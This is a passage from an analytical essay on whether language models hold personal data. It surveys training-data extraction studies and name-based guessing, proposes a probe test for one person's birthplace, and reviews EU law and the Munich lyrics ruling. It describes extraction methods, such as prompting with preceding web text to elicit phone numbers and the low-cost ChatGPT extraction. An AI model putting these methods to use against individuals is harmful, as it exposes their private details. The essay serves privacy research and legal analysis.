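A tester has to work with the finished model, because nobody can retrain a large model with a different birth year each time someone asks what it holds about them. Most published tests for personal data use the model's outputs instead of its activations. These tests show that models reproduce some people's contact details, but also that a correct answer about someone is often a guess based on their name. A probe would face the same problem, and would also have to pick out one true statement from a long list of false ones.

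### Contact details in model outputs

OpenAI's early model GPT-2 continued a short snippet of web text with a man's work address, email address, phone number and fax number. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (2021) calls him Peter W. and reports that his details were found on only six web pages. To look for such cases, Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples and inspected 1,800 to which GPT-2 assigned an unusually high probability. Of these, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data, and about 13 per cent of the 604 included names or contact details of people or companies. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that 200 dollars' worth of queries made ChatGPT output over 10,000 passages of training text, including personal information about dozens of people.

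Searches like these show what a model can reveal, but not how likely it is to repeat a given record. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, estimated this for the Pythia models, whose training text is public. They took 483 hand-checked email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from that text. They then gave each model up to 80 of the tokens that came before the item and let it continue with its most probable tokens. The largest model they tested reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items exactly:

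| Item | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers without country code | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Phone numbers with country code | 1.2% | 4.9% |

For the larger model, these percentages correspond to 42 of 214 email addresses but only 6 of 142 phone numbers.

Even an exact match doesn't prove memorisation, because the preceding text may reveal the answer. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each email address or phone number already appeared in the prompt, using three multilingual models and 32 languages. In the largest model, the overlap averaged 90 per cent for the email addresses it reproduced and 50 per cent for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 85 and 18 per cent. When the overlap was below half, the model reproduced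 almost nothing. Many of its correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only one or two digits.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies mostly measured such cues and not memorisation. I wouldn't go quite that far, because a limit on overlap between prompt and address can exclude addresses that the model has memorised. An email address made from its owner's first and last names overlaps heavily with any prompt that names the owner. Luo and colleagues also ran a better control, which tested addresses that were not in the training data. The models produced some of these too when the cues were strong, so only a higher success rate on the training addresses would be evidence of memory. Subramani and colleagues don't report this comparison, and their 19.6 per cent may include addresses that the model worked out from the preceding text.

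Luo and colleagues also tested eight methods that use a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. On passages containing email addresses, the methods had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60, too close to chance to support a conclusion about any one person.

Researchers disagree about how often text must be repeated in training for a model to memorise it. *Position* (2025) argues that word-for-word recall is overrated as a privacy threat, especially for text that occurred fewer than four times in training. But GPT-2 generated a conversation between two real users whose usernames appear on the web only in two leaked chat logs. A username can occur many times within one log, so this example does not clearly contradict the paper's argument. The risk may be different after fine-tuning. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026)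 studies models fine-tuned on material such as health records. These models can memorise personal details that their task never requires them to output.

### Records, facts and guesses from a name

Records, such as a phone number on a single web page, a clause in a contract or a line from a transcript, may appear in a model's training data in only one form. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite a biography they had seen in one wording but mostly couldn't answer questions about the person. A tester checking for a record should therefore prompt the model with the words that came before it, which requires having the document or a good idea of what it said.

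A public figure's birthplace is easier to test because many texts state it in different words. If a model has connected the place with the name, it should rank the right answer above wrong ones in several phrasings, including some absent from its training data.

A model can also answer correctly without any information about the person. It can guess from the name that someone called Jane is a woman, or that someone with a Portuguese surname speaks Portuguese. Paraphrasing the question doesn't expose such guesses, because the name is the same in every version. The tester has to compare the model's answers about the person with its answers about others who have similar names.

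### Ranking the true attribute against 100 alternatives

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tests whether a model prefers a person's true attribute to other people's. Each claim appears in 11 wordings, such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris", and in each wording the true value competes with 100 alternatives from Wikidata, a public database. The audit computes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of every sentence, which is lower the more probable the model finds it. The score for a person h and a value v is

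s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − mean[NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h′, v)]

where h₀ is a generic subject such as "This person" and the mean is over scrambled names h′, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". Suppose "was born in Leeds" gives an NLL of 14 for the generic subject, 10 for Jane Doe and 13 on average for the scrambled names. The score is (14 − 10) − (14 − 13) = 3. If Leeds is the true value and scores higher than every alternative, the model passes for that wording.

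The generic subject cancels out of the formula because NLL(h₀, v) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the score is 13 − 10. This leaves the scrambled names as the only control for guessing, and they are a poor one. "Enaj" no longer looks like a woman's name, so a model that guesses from "Jane" would still do better with the real name. Other people's names of the same kind would be a fairer comparison.

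Staufer tested 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people on their occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. These are the rates for three of the models:

| Model | Well-known people | Lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no fact memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

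The paper describes the rate both as the share of wordings in which the true value comes first and as a count of facts that pass in all 11 wordings. On either reading, random choice among 101 values would score at most 1 per cent. If one successful wording is enough, LLaMA 3.1-8B scores above 80 per cent on every attribute of the well-known people, but random choice would succeed about 10 per cent of the time, since 1 − (100/101)¹¹ ≈ 0.10. A tester who tries many phrasings and reports the best one needs to allow for this higher chance rate.

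Adding other true facts about the person to the prompt lowered the rates in all the models, even though those facts could help identify the person. Staufer suggests that the extra context makes more continuations plausible. The audit provides little evidence about private individuals, because even the lesser-known people in it have Wikidata entries.

### GPT-4o and 303 ordinary names

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, adapted the audit for commercial models, where outsiders can't score arbitrary sentences. Their tool sends the model a claim that breaks off two characters into the last word, such as "Jane Doe's eye color is bl", and tells it to correct the ending. The tool repeats this in up to five wordings, using the first two characters of each true value and 20 random pairs of characters. It then ranks the completions, mainly by how often each appears,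 and computes a confidence score that measures how strongly they agree.

They tested eight models on 50 attributes of 100 famous people and compared the confidence scores with those for 100 invented names. Confidence was generally higher for the famous people. Grok-3 was the most accurate, with an F1 score of 0.54, and Ministral 8B the least accurate, with 0.16. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true values it finds.) Confident answers could still be wrong. For example, many models kept giving "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number.

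Some of the correct answers about famous people must come from memory. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave at least 83 per cent of birth dates correctly, and Staufer and Morehouse put the chance of guessing a full date at less than one in 35,000. The two characters that the tool reveals could show the day, but about 1,200 combinations of month and year would remain.

For ordinary people the evidence is much less clear. The user studies involved 458 residents of the European Union, but 155 of them only answered a survey. The other 303 tested their own names on GPT-4o, with three attributes each, and judged 45 per cent of the top answers correct:

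| Attribute | People who chose it | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

The paper's main finding is that GPT-4o reached 60 per cent accuracy on 11 attributes, but most of this looks like guessing. GPT-4o did best on attributes that have few possible values or a strong link to the name, and badly on those that would identify someone. Its accuracy was 50 per cent for people who thought their name revealed their background and 28 per cent for those who didn't. One of the 11 attributes is the number of people the participant has killed, for which "0" is a safe answer. The result for another,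 awards received, is based on three people.

Staufer and Morehouse give two reasons to think that guessing doesn't fully explain the results. One is that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits, such as blue eyes, where always answering "brown" would fail. But a blue-eyed participant's entry put the fragment "bl" into the prompts, and few eye colours begin with those letters. Subtracting the results for a generic person should remove some of this help. Asking participants to enter a false value could show how much remains. If the tool then returned "green" to a blue-eyed person who had typed "green", its accuracy would be little evidence of what the model remembers.

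GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 per cent for information that participants had seen or put online and about half that for the rest, but this comparison mixes attributes that differ in how easy they are to guess. Participants said their sex or gender was online in 87 per cent of cases, and the model is nearly always right about it. They said their occupation was online in 83 per cent of cases, yet the model was right about it only 7 per cent of the time. To test whether having information online improves accuracy, one would have to compare accuracy on a single attribute, such as occupation, between people who have it online and people who don't.

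Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that the method can't distinguish memory of a person from generalisation over similar people. They argue that the difference matters less to the person concerned, because the model attaches the same claim to their name either way. That is reasonable if the worry is the model's output about someone, but it doesn't help establish whether training left information about that person in the weights.

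### Features that mark a name as known

A model's activations may show whether it recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Training these networks requires no labels, but the researchers used labels to choose among the directions. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between.

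Each direction's score was the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names. The directions that best separated known from unknown names were mostly in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another, which responds to unknown names, was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The unknown-name directions were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

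When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name direction, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also refuse to answer a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name direction made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Attention seems to be part of the mechanism. When the unknown-name direction is active, later layers attend less to the name, so they retrieve less information from it.

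The Wilson Brown case shows the limits of this signal for a personal-data test. The known-name direction made the model more likely to answer but didn't supply a fact. Recognising a name also doesn't show that the model holds a particular fact about the person being tested, who may share the name with someone famous. A tester could still use the signal as a supplementary check, because a correct answer about "Jane Doe" is more likely to be a guess if the direction is inactive on her name. An inactive direction wouldn't rule out stored facts about her, though, because a model might be able to continue a web page about someone whose name it doesn't recognise in a question.

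Ferrando and colleagues found another direction that predicted, before the answer began, whether a chat model would get it right. Its AUROC was 0.73, so it would often be wrong about individual answers. None of the experiments covered private individuals.

### A contrast-consistent test for one birthplace

No published study appears to have applied CCS to personal data. The nearest work on activations, *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026), studies directions linked to leaking personal details. It notes that usable examples are scarce because ethical concerns rule out real data and ordinary prompts rarely elicit such details. The test described here is therefore derived from results on other kinds of fact, and nobody has measured how well it would work.

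Suppose Jane Doe, a private individual born in Leeds, wants to know whether a model holds her birthplace. The tester needs the model's activations, which in practice means having its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the test on Pythia, Llama or Gemma. Only OpenAI or someone it gives access to could run it on GPT-4o, so Staufer and Morehouse had to rely on outputs.

The tester then writes candidate statements, for example that Jane Doe was born in Leeds, and the same for 99 other British towns of various sizes. Each statement becomes a contrast pair, such as "Was Jane Doe born in Leeds? Yes" and the same question with "No". The probe can't identify a town that is missing from the list. The tester also shouldn't train the probe on these pairs, because a set with one true candidate in 100 gives CCS almost no truth signal to find.

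To test whether a model knows where Jane was born, the tester fits the probe to the birthplaces of other people, half of them correct and half swapped between people with similar names. The tester uses known answers for some of these people to determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", and fixes the direction and the threshold before looking at any result for Jane.

These other people are probably better known than Jane, so the tester should include some obscure people whose birthplaces appear in the training text and whom the model can answer questions about. Even then, the measured accuracy applies only to facts the model can retrieve, and Jane's birthplace may not be one of them.

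The most important comparison is with people who are absent from the training data but have names like Jane's and come from similar places. If the training text is public, as it is for Pythia, the tester can search it to confirm that they don't appear. Otherwise, new combinations of common first names and surnames are a better substitute than made-up first names and surnames, though a real person may have the same name.

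The tester also asks about Leeds for each matched person and ranks the scores. If the model has no information about Jane in particular, her score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 matched people, it would come first by chance one time in 100. With 19, it would come first one time in 20, so a small comparison group can't give strong evidence however high her score is. Testing many attributes also makes a lucky result more likely. If Jane tried 50 unrelated attributes and each had a 1 per cent chance of coming first by luck, at least one would do so about 39 per cent of the time.

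The matched people also show how much a hit is worth. Suppose the test detects 90 per cent of the facts that a model holds, and Jane thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it holds hers. If the test also gives a hit for 30 per cent of absent people, as it easily might for native language, a hit raises her estimate only to 25 per cent:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

If only 1 per cent of absent people get a hit, the same calculation gives 91 per cent. Testing for an attribute that is hard to guess is therefore much more informative, provided the model can retrieve it from a name.

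### One true candidate among many

Jane already knows where she was born. A stranger who wants to find out has a different problem, because most of the candidates are false. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 99 per cent of true statements and 99 per cent of false ones. With 100 candidate towns, the expected numbers are:

| | Number of candidates | Flagged as true |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 |
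| False | 99 | 0.99 |

A flagged town is therefore the right one only half the time. This is an optimistic case, since CCS reached 99 per cent accuracy on large cities in a fixed sentence template. At 90 per cent accuracy, the probe would flag 9.9 false towns on average and the true one with probability 0.9, so only one flagged town in 12 would be right.

The stranger could take the highest-scoring town instead of every town above a threshold. This avoids having to choose among flagged towns, but the top score may still go to a false town that suits Jane's name. The probe is much more useful if the stranger can rule out most of the list by other means. If two equally likely towns remain, a statement that a 99 per cent accurate probe flags as true is right 99 per cent of the time.

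An eight-digit phone number has 100 million possible values. A probe with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would flag about a million wrong numbers, and probably the right one too. Ranking the numbers by probe score wouldn't solve this, because with an AUROC of 0.99, about a million wrong numbers would still score higher than the right one on average. For a flagged number to be right even half the time, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100 million.

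The main obstacle is that a yes-or-no score contains very little information compared with the 26.6 bits needed to identify one number. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, because at 1,000 short texts per second, a machine could process both halves of all 100 million contrast pairs in a little over two days.

For a record such as a phone number, an output test is a better choice than a truth probe. A model that has memorised the number can write it out one digit at a time, choosing among ten possibilities at each step, so the tester doesn't have to list candidate numbers. But the model usually needs the right preceding text, and even with it Pythia-6.9B reproduced only 6 of 142 phone numbers. A truth probe would presumably miss many of the same records, because its question lacks that text.

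### What the test could expose or rule out

A probe of this kind could harm someone's privacy by confirming a suspicion. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an applicant has a certain illness and runs the probe on an open model. A positive result would raise the estimate to 84 per cent if the probe were 99 per cent accurate on such claims, and to 32 per cent if it were 90 per cent accurate. Both figures hold only if the model has the information, which seems unlikely for most private individuals. GPT-4o got none of the nine medical conditions right in the user study.

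The employer might also "confirm" something false. The probe could score a rumour as true if many websites had repeated it. Models can also attach the wrong facts to a real person. In one sample, GPT-2 named a man as the killer in a real murder case, when he was the victim of an unrelated crime. A positive result would be especially misleading if the employer mistook the probe for a lie detector that could catch the model's errors.

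The same test offers much less to someone who hopes to show that a model holds nothing about them. Suppose it detects 60 per cent of the facts that a model holds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of those it doesn't. A negative result would then lower a suspicion of 50 per cent only to about 29 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.29

The 60 per cent figure is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for private individuals. A negative result about Leeds also doesn't show whether the model holds facts about Jane's employer, her phone number or anything else the tester didn't write a statement about.

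A developer who wanted to tell Jane what the model might hold about her could start by searching the training text for her name. The search could turn up facts that nobody had thought to test, and the developer could prompt the model with the words preceding each fact to check whether it repeats the fact. The search alone wouldn't show which details the model retained, and it could miss texts that describe Jane without naming her.

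## European law on personal data inside a trained model

If a developer's training text names Jane Doe, data protection law covers the training. Both sides of the main European dispute accept this, but they disagree about whether the trained model's weights are personal data. If they are, Jane may have rights over the model itself, and the law may apply to anyone who keeps a copy. If they aren't, her rights over a chatbot cover only what people type into it and what it outputs.

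The governing law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. It doesn't apply to anonymous information. Deciding whether a person is identifiable requires considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the GDPR's definition of personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to ensure that the GDPR is applied consistently, answered no. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and someone may be able to extract it. Authorities therefore have to assess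 each model separately.

Some models can't be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that voice, or one designed to supply personal data from its training text when asked about someone. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data the developer used:

- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
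- someone obtains it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

The Board says both likelihoods should be "insignificant" but gives no number. Authorities should consider the training data and method, who can access the model, what other information those people have, what it would cost them to get more, and the available technology. Authorities may demand more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. They should also consider direct access to the model, because an output filter can make queries safer without preventing extraction from the weights.

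The developer has to document all this. Ideally, the Board wants the records to include risk assessments, the measures taken at each stage, and reports of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from these records that effective measures made the model anonymous, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Good test results are evidence only that the model resists the attacks the testers tried, so they don't prove that it is anonymous.

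If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully but then made the model anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR would not apply to running it, as long as running it involves no personal data. If personal data remains in the model, authorities decide case by case whether the original breach makes later use unlawful.

The opinion guides authorities and does not rule on any named model. GPT-4o and GPT-5 could supply most of the famous people's birth dates in Staufer and Morehouse's test, which suggests that a strict reading would probably exclude most general chatbots, though the Board does not say so. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) take the general view that a model trained on personal data memorises some of it, so the GDPR continues to apply after training. The law firm VISCHER (2024)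 takes a position in between. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, and would decide for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt.

### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had already taken the opposite view in July 2024. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, starts from the way models split text into tokens. "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". A model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which the authority regards as a pattern in the language, not as information about a woman called Mia Müller.

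The authority contrasts this with cases from the EU's Court of Justice. The function of a seemingly meaningless identifier, such as an IP address or a vehicle identification number, is to point to a particular device or car, and through it to a person. Tokens and the learned relationships between them have no such function. On this view, the information in a model doesn't "relate" to anyone, so it doesn't matter what means someone might have for extracting it.

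This argument shows that single tokens contain no personal data, but neither do single letters in a paper file. The important question is whether the weights connect a whole name with a fact, and the birth dates suggest that they sometimes do. The Board also accepts in its opinion that information can relate to a person when its encoding hides the connection, and applies this to model parameters in particular. HmbBfDI cites the Danish authority's comparison of a model with a statistical report that contains only aggregated data. The comparison suits a model that has learned how many people called Jane are women, but not GPT-2, which reproduced one particular man's phone number.

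Under the Court's case law, a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. HmbBfDI also argues that extracting training data could be excluded on both grounds. It says the 200 dollars that researchers spent extracting text from ChatGPT paid only for 25 million queries, and not for their expertise or for comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. It is reasonable to object that 200 dollars wasn't the full cost, but someone who already knows Jane's phone number can recognise it without an archive, and the weights of an open model are available without breaking through any protection.

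Writing for the International Center for Law and Economics, a policy institute, Kristian Stout (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs Are Not Databases* that word-for-word memorisation is rare, that parameters encode probabilities instead of records, and that privacy risk arises mainly when a model produces output. In recent tests, large models continued with the original text for only about 1 to 4 per cent of short excerpts.

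Stout's rate of about 0.1 per cent for GPT-2 is misleading. He divides the confirmed extractions by all the samples generated, but the researchers inspected only a small fraction of those samples, so nobody knows how many of the others contained copied text. A low average also doesn't answer the Board's question, which is about the likelihood for any one person. A model might reproduce Jane's number only once in a million ordinary outputs, yet do so every time someone enters the line that preceded it on her web page.

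The legal part of Stout's paper covers American statutes on health records, credit reports and similar subjects, which mostly impose liability for using or disclosing data. The paper therefore offers some technical support for the Hamburg position but no support from European law.

In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could. The change would matter most for coded records, where one organisation has the data and another has the key. It would probably matter less for a language model that gives a birthplace in response to a full name, because the name already identifies the person, at least if it is unusual.

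### Access, correction and erasure

The GDPR gives people the right to find out what data an organisation processes about them (Article 15), to have errors corrected (Article 16) and, under certain conditions, to have data erased (Article 17). Organisations also have a general duty to keep personal data accurate.

According to HmbBfDI, a person who enters their name into a chatbot and gets false information about themselves can demand access, correction and, where applicable, erasure for the chatbot's input and output. It holds that they can't demand changes to the model and that the duty of accuracy doesn't apply to the model itself. If the weights do contain personal data, these rights would seem to cover the model too. The Board's opinion asks authorities to ensure respect for all data-subject rights but doesn't explain how a developer should correct a weight.

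The privacy organisation noyb raised this problem in April 2024 in a complaint about ChatGPT to the Austrian data protection authority. The complaint concerned a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him.

Stout cites this complaint as an example of an accuracy or defamation problem, which he distinguishes from a leak of training data. The distinction helps identify what went wrong technically, but it matters less under the GDPR. The EDPB expressly includes inaccurate personal data that a model inferred statistically, and even on Hamburg's view the complainant would have rights over the output. So a developer can't dismiss a complaint about a false birth date just by showing that the model guessed it.

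### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) noted in 2024 that the EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on whether language models store personal data. A German court has since decided a related question in copyright law. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and on 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

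In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the two sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the song lyrics at issue. When given a song's title and asked for its lyrics, ChatGPT produced large parts of them almost word for word. According to the headnotes, a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original text with the output from a simple prompt. The court held that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself an act of copying, separate from reproducing them in an answer.

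OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify where in the model the lyrics were. The court rejected this because it was enough that the model could generate recognisable lyrics, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. The court's press release, reproduced in PwC's *LG München*, adds that the lyrics were too long and complex for the model's output to match them by coincidence, and that holding them only as probability values made no difference.

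OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that the company says the court misunderstood how models work, arguing that they learn statistical relationships and store no retrievable copies. On 31 July 2026, the same chamber again ruled largely for GEMA, in a case against the music generator Suno over six pieces of music. That judgment isn't final either, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* reported the same day that the OpenAI case still had no final decision.

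Other lawyers and judges disagree. In November 2025, the High Court in London found that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store Getty Images' photographs. Förster (2026) reports that German scholars are split over the OpenAI judgment. One calls it convincing at its core, while another objects that a model's parameters don't represent any particular work.

The Munich ruling weakens the argument that a model can't contain text because its parameters are probabilities. It doesn't decide whether a model contains personal data, because copying a work and processing information about a person are different legal concepts. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court dismissed GEMA's separate claims that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people.

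The court's method of proof could also work for some personal data. If Jane's phone number was in the training text and the model reliably gives the full number in response to a simple question, the match is probably not a coincidence. The method wouldn't work for her native language, which a model can guess from her name. GEMA didn't need a probe because the model's output was enough to prove its case.

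### Probe results as evidence that data remains

The EDPB's list of tests includes attribute inference and reconstruction of training data, but not activation probes. HmbBfDI's paper doesn't discuss probes either. The uses of probes described below are therefore inferred from the two authorities' general principles, and neither authority has endorsed them.

Under the Board's test, a probe could count as a means of extraction. A footnote defines extraction to include deducing personal data from the model itself, with little or no use of a query interface. This fits a tester who reads an open model's activations while it processes statements about Jane. The tester runs prompts, but the evidence comes from the activations rather than the model's answer.

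A high score for "Jane Doe was born in Leeds" would not be enough to show that the model retains data about Jane, because the model might be guessing from her name. The Board asks whether someone can obtain data about people whose data the developer used for training, so the tester has to rule out such a guess. Comparing Jane with similar people who are absent from the training data is therefore legally important as well as scientifically useful. If her score is no higher than theirs, the result doesn't show that the model retains anything about her, although a chatbot that states the guess may still be producing personal data.

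If she clearly scores higher, the result could matter a great deal, because a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant for every person in the training data. One convincing case would count against a claim of anonymity even if the probe found nothing about thousands of others. The case need not be certain. If a probe flags one town out of 100 equally likely candidates and such flags are right half the time, the probability of that town rises from 1% to 50%. The European Data Protection Board's reference to "probabilistic" extraction suggests that such a gain could be relevant, but the Board doesn't say how large a gain has to be.

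A probe adds little if a chatbot already gives people's birth dates when asked. It would be more useful for a model that refuses to answer or has an output filter, because ordinary questions can't show what the weights contain.

On Hamburg's view, the same result would have little legal effect. HmbBfDI could say that the connection between Jane and Leeds appears only when someone runs a prompt containing both names, which is processing by an AI system rather than storage in a model. But if the result held up in the comparison with similar people, it would contradict the factual claim that training removes all references to specific individuals. HmbBfDI would then have to rely on its interpretation of "relating to" and on the effort that a probe requires.

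### Probe results as evidence of anonymity or erasure

A developer might also submit negative probe results to show that a model is anonymous. Under the Board's rule about testing, these results would show only that the model resists that kind of probe. A weak probe would make the model look safer than it is, and CCS recovered only 15 per cent of the available signal in the hardest test with planted errors. An authority should therefore ask how often the probe detects facts the model is known to contain, and whether a supervised probe or a decoder finds more.

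Sampling makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer tests 3,000 randomly chosen people from the training data and confirms no hits. If the probe would detect a fact about 0.1 per cent of all the people in that data, a sample of this size would still contain no hits about 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

In an invented example, a developer's probe detects no facts about anyone in a sample, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the share of people with a detectable fact is below 0.1 per cent. If the probe detects only 60 per cent of the facts that the model holds, the limit rises to about 0.17 per cent. With 10 million people in the training data, the model could still hold a fact about almost 17,000 of them. A clean sample therefore can't establish that the likelihood is insignificant for any one person. The sample would be more convincing alongside evidence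 about the training itself, such as the removal of names or the use of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can influence the weights.

The legal standard for erasure may be easier to meet than Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal. Under the GDPR, only means reasonably likely to be used count towards identification. A fact that someone could recover only with enormous computing power might therefore remain in the weights without making them personal data. Retraining of the kind Deeb and Roger used takes far less computing power than that. An authority that accepted a probe's accuracy falling to chance as proof of erasure would overlook this fairly easy way to recover the data.

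Testing also requires personal data. To check whether Jane's birthplace is gone, the developer has to keep a record of it, at least until the test is over, and needs other real people's birthplaces to fit the probe. The developer would need a legal basis for using this data. A privacy-minded developer might prefer to fit the probe on facts about cities and countries, if the probe still worked on facts about people.

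If Hamburg is right, a developer doesn't need any of this testing to comply with an erasure request directed at a chatbot. The developer would have to deal with Jane's data in the chatbot's input and output, for example by filtering out her birthplace. A probe might still find the birthplace in the model's activations, but that would not mean the developer had broken the law.
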